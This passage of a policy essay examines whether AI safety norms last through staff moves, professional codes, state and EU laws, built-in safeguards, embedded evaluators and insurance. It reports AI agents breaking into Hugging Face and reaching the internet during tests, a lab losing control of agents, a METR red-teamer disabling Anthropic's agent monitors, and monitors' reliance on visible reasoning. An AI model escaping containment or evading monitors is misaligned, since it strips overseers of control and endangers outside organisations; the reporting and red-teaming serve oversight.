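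Whether Anthropic's founders were carrying OpenAI's norm is less clear, since they left partly because they disagreed with the company. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei wanted to build a more trusted model. According to The Decoder, Amodei also differed with Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, from 2016 onwards, at first over how cautiously to develop AI. By 2018 and 2019 they were also fighting over control of the language model projects and credit for them, and Amodei later felt sidelined. The founders may have brought their own convictions to Anthropic as much as any practice they learned at OpenAI.

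They also brought the know-how to build very large models, which gave OpenAI a serious competitor. In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, an extra team raises the risk of disaster, even if it is as careful as the others. The same job changes may therefore have both spread safety practices and increased the competitive pressure on them.

OpenAI was still careful about releases after the group left. It spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and gave early access to an organization founded by Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. They didn't need to hire the people who wrote Anthropic's policy because they could read it.

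Holden Karnofsky's career shows that the same person can help establish a norm and later weaken it. He sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, and then joined Anthropic, where he led the rewrite that removed the pause commitment from the company's safety framework. Knowing the idea well may have made him more willing to revise the first version.

### Later moves

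| Researcher | Path |
|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, then co-founded Safe Superintelligence (2024) |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, then Anthropic (2024) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, then Anthropic (2024), then Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
| Tomek Korbak | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| Jasmine Wang | OpenAI as an intern (2019), later the UK AI Security Institute, then OpenAI (2025) |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research (2023), then OpenAI |

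Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, are the best-documented examples of people bringing a norm into a company. According to Korbak and colleagues, they started the 2025 paper on readable reasoning before any of them joined OpenAI as staff researchers. At OpenAI, Korbak worked on monitorability and investigated why it had dropped in models like Astra. Balesni, who had been among the first to notice that models were becoming aware of tests, evaluated alignment there. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

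OpenAI was already interested in monitoring reasoning and presumably hired Korbak and Balesni partly for that reason, so their arrival doesn't show that they changed its views. They probably did change what the company could do, because measuring monitorability well is hard to learn from a paper. Balesni's talks with other companies also depended on relationships outside OpenAI, which the company can't preserve just by keeping his files.

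None of the six moved to a company that experts graded poorly in the December 2025 scorecard, such as xAI or Meta. Safety norms would make the most difference at those companies, but researchers who care about safety have little reason to want to work there.

Pay can still draw people to such companies. During the 2025 talent wars that Curi describes, Meta recruited heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. In December the experts still graded Meta's safety practices clearly below those of the three companies it had recruited from. If norms travelled easily with staff, one might expect Meta to be catching up by then. This is a weak test, though, because only a few months had passed and Meta mostly wanted people who could build stronger models.

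The six researchers are also a biased sample, since reporters tend to cover founders, team leaders and people who resign publicly. For example, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers researchers who quit OpenAI and Anthropic in the same week of February 2026 and warned of risks. A safety specialist who quietly takes a job at a bank doesn't make the news. To measure how norms travel, someone would have to list everyone on a company's safety teams in a given year and find out where each person went, much as the Michigan studies did with inventors.

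### Who is left behind?

Each researcher who brings a norm to one company takes a defender of it away from another. Suppose a company has a costly safety check only if at least 25 of its researchers would object to going without it. These numbers are invented:

| | Objectors before | Objectors after ten move from A to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | A has 30, B has 30 | A has 20, B has 40 | A drops the check |
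| Concentrated in A | A has 50, B has 20 | A has 40, B has 30 | B adopts the check |

When a careful researcher changes jobs, the total number of careful researchers stays the same, but the number of companies with a given safety check can change. If a company loses the check when the researcher leaves for a company that already has it, one company has the check instead of two. If the researcher leaves a company that can keep the check going and brings it to one that lacks it, two companies have it instead of one. Leike and Schulman's moves from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 look more like the first case, because OpenAI was losing safety leaders and Anthropic already had plenty. Korbak's move from Anthropic to OpenAI looks more like the second.

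Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to be early signers of the July 2026 petition, which is some sign that like-minded people have gathered at Anthropic. But working there may also change people's views, so the difference doesn't have to come from who chose to work there.

The Michigan experiment suggests that departures can hurt a company more than the drop in headcount indicates. Marx and colleagues (2015) found that after Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its inventors became 35 percent more likely to leave the state, while inventors in states that still did not enforce them became 32 percent less likely to move away. The effect was strongest among inventors who collaborated more and whose patents had more influence. Safety researchers leave for different reasons, but among them too, those with the best offers can leave most easily.

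A company can replace researchers who leave, as OpenAI did when it hired Korbak, Wang and Balesni after the departures of 2024. The replacements may know the methods as well as their predecessors did, but they are less likely to know why the company introduced a particular check, or to have the standing to stop someone from removing it.

### A profession without a licence

A norm would depend less on where particular people work if all AI researchers saw it as part of their job. Doctors have something close to this because most countries require them to hold a licence, and a regulator can end their career at every hospital by taking it away. Licensing also helps a doctor refuse an improper order, because the hospital can't legally replace them with someone unlicensed. Licensing covers engineers less fully. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a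 bridge, but many states exempt engineers who design products inside a manufacturing company.

AI researchers don't need a licence to work, so one who was fired for faking a safety test could join a rival the next month. A researcher could just as easily be fired for refusing to fake the test.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. Kremer, in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, explains that professions have used such codes to convince the public that they deserve to regulate themselves, which required them to deter bad conduct, usually through an ethics board and the threat of sanctions. ACM calls its current code and worked examples "just the starting point", and its ethics committee offers case studies and an advice blog. ACM can discipline its members, but people don't have to be members to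 write software.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to decide what they would do in 11 situations, many adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. About half learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others learned that its culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

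The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to build software that evaded a test, as were 21 of the 56 who didn't.

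Codes may still be useful despite the experiment's result. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Nobody's job was at stake, either. Some earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

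Knowing about a real scandal seemed to matter more than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Perhaps those students already cared more about ethics and so followed such news. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest that examples with known consequences may influence developers where a list of principles doesn't. If they are right, published accounts of AI incidents could strengthen safety norms more than another statement of values would.

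For a shared attitude to become a professional rule, violations would have to count against researchers at their next job as well as their current one. Someone outside the companies would have to judge violations, and the rule would have to be precise enough for them to do so. An example is a ban on signing a system card that leaves out a failed test. Researchers could start enforcing such a rule without a law by refusing to work with anyone who had broken it, but this boycott would be hard to maintain when one job offer can be worth more than most people earn in a lifetime.

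A government could instead require a licensed person to sign each safety report, as an engineer signs the plans for a bridge. This would affect far fewer people than licensing every AI researcher, and would give the signers a strong reason to resist pressure from their employer. But it would be hard to decide what a licensed person has to know. Bridge engineers can rely on methods that have worked for decades, while an AI safety exam written in 2023 might have covered quick biology tests that were too easy for Anthropic's models by early 2026.

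## Does writing a norm into law make it last?

Lawmakers have so far put legal duties on AI companies instead of licensing the people who work for them, and have based most of those duties on what the leading companies already did. California's legislature wrote in the findings of SB 53, the frontier AI law the state enacted in September 2025, that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. New York's legislature put nearly the same sentence into its law, the RAISE Act. Large developers can therefore no longer stop publishing a framework, but they can still change most of the commitments in it.

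### What the laws fix

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, theft of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for thresholds or safeguards.

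SB 53 also made system cards a legal requirement. A developer must publish a report no later than the day it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's report must summarise its risk tests, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A company that released a frontier model weeks before its model card, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now break the law.

The final RAISE Act, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), imposes nearly the same duties as California's law from 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. It also creates a state office, funded by large developers, with the power to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. By October 2026 Illinois had also enacted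 a frontier AI law, according to AEI.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. These duties have applied since August 2025. A code of practice, published a month earlier, turns them into specific steps, such as writing a framework and sending a risk report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

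| Law | What is fixed | What the company can rewrite | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Thresholds, safeguards and any pause | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, but with 72 hours to report incidents; file a statement with the state | Thresholds, safeguards and any pause | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
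| EU AI Act, for companies that sign the code | Assess and reduce serious risks; report on them before release; report serious incidents | Thresholds and its definition of acceptable risk, though the AI Office can object | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for the largest companies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum fine under the EU's rules would be $600 million. In the two-company game earlier, a penalty changed a company's choice only if it outweighed the gain from dropping the norm. A $1 million fine is unlikely to do that, although the bad publicity from losing a case might.

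### Deleting a pause commitment

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has promised in its framework to stop training if its model reaches a certain threshold before the right safeguards are ready. The laws leave room for the developer to delete that promise on 1 March and carry on training when the model reaches the threshold on 1 June, even though the safeguards aren't ready.

Under California law, the company has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't define what counts as a good reason. In June the company is following its current framework, so it hasn't broken any promise the state can enforce. If it had kept the promise in the framework and then broken it, the attorney general could have sought a fine.

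The company could even wait until 1 June to delete the promise. The 30 days start when it makes the change, so the public might not learn of the deletion until the company has passed the point where it had said it would stop.

In New York, the outcome is the same from January 2027. The new office can write rules requiring companies to disclose more, but the law doesn't explicitly allow it to restore a promise that a company has deleted.

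**In the EU**, a company that signed the code would have to update its framework and tell the AI Office why. In June it would still have to decide whether the model's risks were acceptable, and under the code it could proceed only if they were. The company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so it could loosen that too. But the AI Office could object, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model taken off the EU market. Of the three laws, only this one would let officials stop a release regardless of what the company's framework promised, though they have much less control over training outside the EU.

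SB 53 may not have covered the pause commitment that Anthropic deleted in February 2026. That commitment was in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, describes this framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that a court might decide the definition covers both documents, but nobody has tested this. If a company can keep its more demanding promises in a separate document, the law protects only the less demanding ones.

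### Who decides whether a company has complied?

The duty to follow a framework also depends on how clearly the company wrote it. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear.

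xAI had an even more precise rule. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and said the rule didn't apply to a model designed for programming. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company could make the same argument under it.

Only the state attorney general can sue over such disputes, and a vague promise is harder to enforce, so a company has a reason to write its framework loosely. Outside auditors could help by publishing their reading of the rules before a dispute reaches court. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed, according to the bill history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

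### What New York took out

Deleting a pause commitment would have mattered much less under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. That version, printed in New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A company could not have changed that rule by editing its own framework, and the state could have asked a court for an order to enforce it. The rule would not have stopped a company from training such a model.

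Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection has some merit, because a company can't easily tell in advance which risks a court will consider unreasonable. But the amendments removed the ban instead of defining it more precisely. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. The limit for a first violation is now $1 million instead of $10 million, and for each later one it is $3 million instead of $30 million.

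Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. The first version included cases where a frontier model acted without a user's request in a way that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified. Under the final version, as under SB 53, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

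In 2024, California's legislature also passed a bill, SB 1047, that barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In both states, the duties that survived were mostly ones that leading developers already accepted, such as publishing frameworks and test results. Writing those duties into law is useful, but it mainly affects companies that had lagged behind and does less to stop a leading developer from dropping a promise.

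### How easily can governments change the law?

Some laws are easier to reverse than a company's own policy. A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone. In October 2023 President Biden signed one that required developers of very large models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than 15 months, about half as long as Anthropic's pause commitment.

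Legislation takes longer to change than a company's framework. New York's amendments had to pass both chambers and took nearly three months from introduction to Hochul's signature, even though she and the legislature had already agreed on them. Anthropic can change its framework on the day it publishes a new one. The slower process gives opponents of a change time to organise, but it protects a norm only if they are strong enough to block the change.

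The EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, just before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month by The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

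The Omnibus is weaker evidence of erosion than its timing suggests. It postponed the duties without repealing them, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It left in place the duties for developers of general-purpose models, including those covered by the code of practice, and added a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. Still, 16 months or more is a long delay when AI changes this quickly, and a second delay would make it harder to believe that the postponed duties will ever apply.

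### Attempts to override the states

SB 53 gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict, so Congress could end much of it without California's agreement. It has tried several times:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In November 2025 Republicans tried to revive the idea, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed.
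- In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- In July 2026 the same two members and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules.
- In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

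None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. President Trump also signed an order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by order. Six months later, states were passing more AI laws than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Safety norms could survive a federal override of state laws if the federal law replaced the state duties instead of only removing them. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Senate draft would create a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the government block models, according to Stan's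 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The government could then stop a release even if the developer had deleted its own promise to pause. By contrast, the White House's proposals of March 2026, as Gallagher describes them, would override state laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent checks.

### Pressure in the other direction

Incidents can also strengthen a law. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had itself disclosed the break-in,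 although SB 53's rules did not cover it.

OpenAI's request would restore only part of what New York removed from its definition of an incident. It would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, but not an attack on the developer's own computers, which could be an early sign of a model escaping control. The request is still better evidence of a strengthening norm than a general statement in favour of regulation, because the change would have applied to OpenAI's own recent conduct.

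California sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for an amendment, accusing the company of endangering the public and misleading it about safety, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, tested dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

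Federal officials are also using an older law, which has long let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* by CBS News. Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is still investigating and may find no violation.

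Old, general laws like these could last longer than laws written for AI. They don't rely on a compute threshold that can go out of date, and repealing them would affect other industries too. They can also make a voluntary promise partly enforceable. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test but doesn't, officials can argue that this was deception, even if no AI law required the monitoring.

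But a company can avoid a claim of deception by promising less. It could openly withdraw a pause commitment and then continue development, much as it could under SB 53. Enforcement may therefore make companies more honest about their safety practices but more reluctant to announce ambitious ones. The nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids this problem because it concerns the danger to the public rather than what the company promised. If the court accepts it, developers will have a reason to contain their models whatever their frameworks require. But such cases usually begin after something has gone wrong and can take years.

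### Do the largest companies benefit?

A common objection to AI safety laws is that established companies support them to burden smaller rivals. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, while he was the White House's AI adviser. Economists have seen this in other industries, where a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over far more sales than a small one can.

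SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act limit this problem by exempting smaller companies from most duties. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework, though it must still report critical incidents and publish basic information about its models. A company that trains only models below the compute threshold has none of these duties. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

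The revenue threshold can still put a growing company at a disadvantage against larger competitors. If complying hypothetically cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while one that had just passed $500 million would spend 2 percent. But training a frontier model costs so much that compliance is unlikely to decide whether the smaller company survives.

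Large companies may gain more from writing the rules than from keeping rivals out. A developer that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it expects to meet and present its compliance with the law as evidence that it is safe. Gallagher contrasts this with financial reporting in the United States, where an independent board with expert staff, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules that companies' auditors apply. She acknowledges the policy analyst Dean Ball's opposing argument that AI changes too fast for officials to know which standards are best.

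An independent board could revise technical standards more quickly than a legislature, and no company could delete a standard on its own. The board would need members who understand frontier models, but most people who do work for the companies it would oversee. Accounting has a similar problem, since many experts on its rules come from the large firms that apply them. The American accounting board requires its members to cut their ties with former employers. An AI board could copy this rule, but a researcher with unsold shares in a frontier developer might have to give up a lot of money to join.

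## Do installed tools and customer demands keep a norm in place?

A safeguard that several departments have built into a product is harder for a company to remove than a promise. A practice that customers insist on is also hard to drop. Built-in safeguards and customer demands can therefore keep a norm in place without a law, although customers sometimes push a company to drop a norm.

### How Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards

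Anthropic's ASL-3 protection consists mainly of classifiers, separate AI models that block exchanges that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

According to Karnofsky, inventing a classifier that resists jailbreaks was only part of the job. Staff also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, make them run cheaply, and keep adjusting those systems as the classifiers improved. They dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decided who could be exempted. They also worked with partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms so that they would run the same classifiers.

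The people involved reported to different managers and often had other priorities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, met regularly with many departments and took part in decisions across the company that might weaken the safeguards. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without a policy very like its 2023 one, which made clear to everyone that the company's leaders wanted that protection. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

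The policy also led Anthropic to limit how fast data can leave its systems. To take a hypothetical case, if a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and the limit were 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work.

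Anthropic also published a report on how the safeguards work. When staff consider loosening a filter, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### Does what a company has built outlast what it has only promised?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the ASL-3 safeguards and dropped the promise to pause. An example with invented numbers shows why a company might keep one and drop the other. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million to build and $4 million a year to run, and saves the company $6 million a year in legal risk and bad publicity. Over five years, a company without the safeguard would spend $40 million to save $30 million, so it has no financial reason to build it. A company that already has the safeguard would spend only another $20 million to save the same amount, so it keeps the safeguard running.

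The money already spent on the safeguard helps keep it in place only while it is still worth running. If running it came to cost more than $6 million a year, the company would do better to switch it off, however much it had spent on building it. Anthropic's classifiers have become cheaper to run. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that a research version cut the success rate of jailbreaks in its tests from 86 to 4.4 percent but added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run the model. In January 2026, it reported that a new version added only about 1 percent.

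Several other cases don't fit the rule that built things stay and promises go:

| Practice | Built or only promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers | Built | Kept |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Promised | Dropped after 29 months |
| Anthropic's quick biology tests | Built | Stopped giving useful evidence of low risk |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Built | Closed |
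| Anthropic's ban on two military uses | Promised | Kept, at great commercial risk |

For 20 months, the ASL-3 safeguards existed only as Anthropic's written commitment to have them ready, and that commitment led the company to build them. Karnofsky argues that a target works when it is ambitious but achievable. Protecting some subjects against jailbreaks fit that description, but protecting model weights against state-backed thieves within two years did not, and staff made much less progress on it. A promise may therefore be most useful before anyone has to enforce it, because it gets people to build something they later have reason to keep.

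A safeguard can also stay in place but leave a large gap in what it covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where people rate Claude's answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, and that about 50,000 people with access generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

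The policy still required the safeguards during those 11 months, and customers still encountered them every day. This looks more like the drift that Rasmussen described than a decision to weaken the norm. Outsiders learned of the gap from one of the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in version 3.0, which is a reason to value those reports.

### Shared testing software

Evaluation software can help keep a norm in place across several organisations. The best-known example is Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists mainly of a set of problems, a procedure for having the model attempt them, and a way to score the results. Once someone has written a test, others can run it on a different model with little extra work. METR and Apollo Research both switched to Inspect from other tools, much like late adopters in Arthur's model.

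Installed tools and customer demands support the norm that developers should test their models, but they do much less to keep the tests informative and nothing to make a company act on a bad result. Shared tools can also spread outdated assumptions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, with a tester asking questions as a user would. Such tests reveal little about an agent that works alone for hours.

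Outside testing also needs safe test environments. OpenAI disclosed incidents, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which its models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations, including AISI. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests. It called for evaluators and companies to work together to improve their standards for test environments.

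### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators now work more closely with the companies they assess. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's models, and the company published METR's independent review alongside it. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the AI agents that companies use internally.

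In June, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors, because their planning would usually be visible in their reasoning. That protection will weaken if models continue to do more of their planning without writing it down.

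In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI that month, but Anthropic began first. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff now had nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The company gave them computers and office space, and has no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

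METR had already agreed to an earlier review on older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

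METR had much more access for the assessment it published on 5 November, but could show the public less of what it found, so readers have to rely more on its judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered to its findings.

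The blogger Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that this trust is misplaced. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

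Gyges is right about the legal position, but METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the company had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. The review appeared five days before Anthropic's own announcement about its AI research threshold. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind, but Anthropic would have had more to explain if it had just rejected the finding.

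Evaluators who have desks and accounts at a company are a partly installed safeguard. Anthropic could remove them in a day, but people would notice, and METR could describe in general terms what it had been working on. A company that grants access separately for each assessment can restrict it less visibly. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted information for METR's and Redwood's investigation of its agents, though the question does not establish that it had. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing their work after it has reviewed the text for confidentiality and accuracy.

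### What customers ask for

Business customers commonly ask an AI supplier for evidence of good security, reliable service, a promise not to train on their data and protection against copyright claims. A failure in any of these would hurt them directly. But each customer gets only a small share of the benefit from protection against catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion by 1 in 100,000. That is worth $10 million a year to the world, but only $10 a year to a customer that would bear a millionth of the damage. If the safeguard also mistakenly blocks some of that customer's work, costing it $5,000 a year, the customer has a good reason to complain.

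In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, complained to Anthropic that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to allow those requests. This was probably the right decision, because the CDC has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But each exemption makes a filter a little harder to manage, and customers rarely ask for a stricter one.

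Government buyers have done more to support early norms. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model or system cards and an acceptable use policy. This gives AI companies that want federal customers a commercial reason to keep publishing cards. However, the instruction was meant to ensure that models were accurate and politically neutral, and a card could satisfy it without covering biological weapons. The EU's model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, similarly focus on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight of a particular system.

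### Certification and insurance

Companies can also show customers that they are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard, published in December 2023, lists 38 controls, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing a system's effects on people. An outside auditor certifies the organisation, normally for three years, with yearly checks in between. Amazon's cloud business announced its certification in November 2024 and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, both about a year after the standard was published.

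A certificate makes some habits harder to drop, since a company that stops keeping records or reviewing risks could lose it and have to explain the loss to customers. But the standard doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, so its auditors may make as little difference to safety as the auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

Insurers could demand more, as the nuclear operators' insurer did when it tied premiums to INPO's grades. So far many have preferred to avoid the risk, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect the customer's precautions against it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative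 AI in January 2026.

Some specialists do offer cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. It mainly serves businesses worried that agents will leak data or give customers false information. Developers' own cover is small compared with the damage a catastrophe would cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of SB 53's damage threshold for a catastrophe. A company also has little reason to insure against losses greater than its total assets, because it would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest.

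### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

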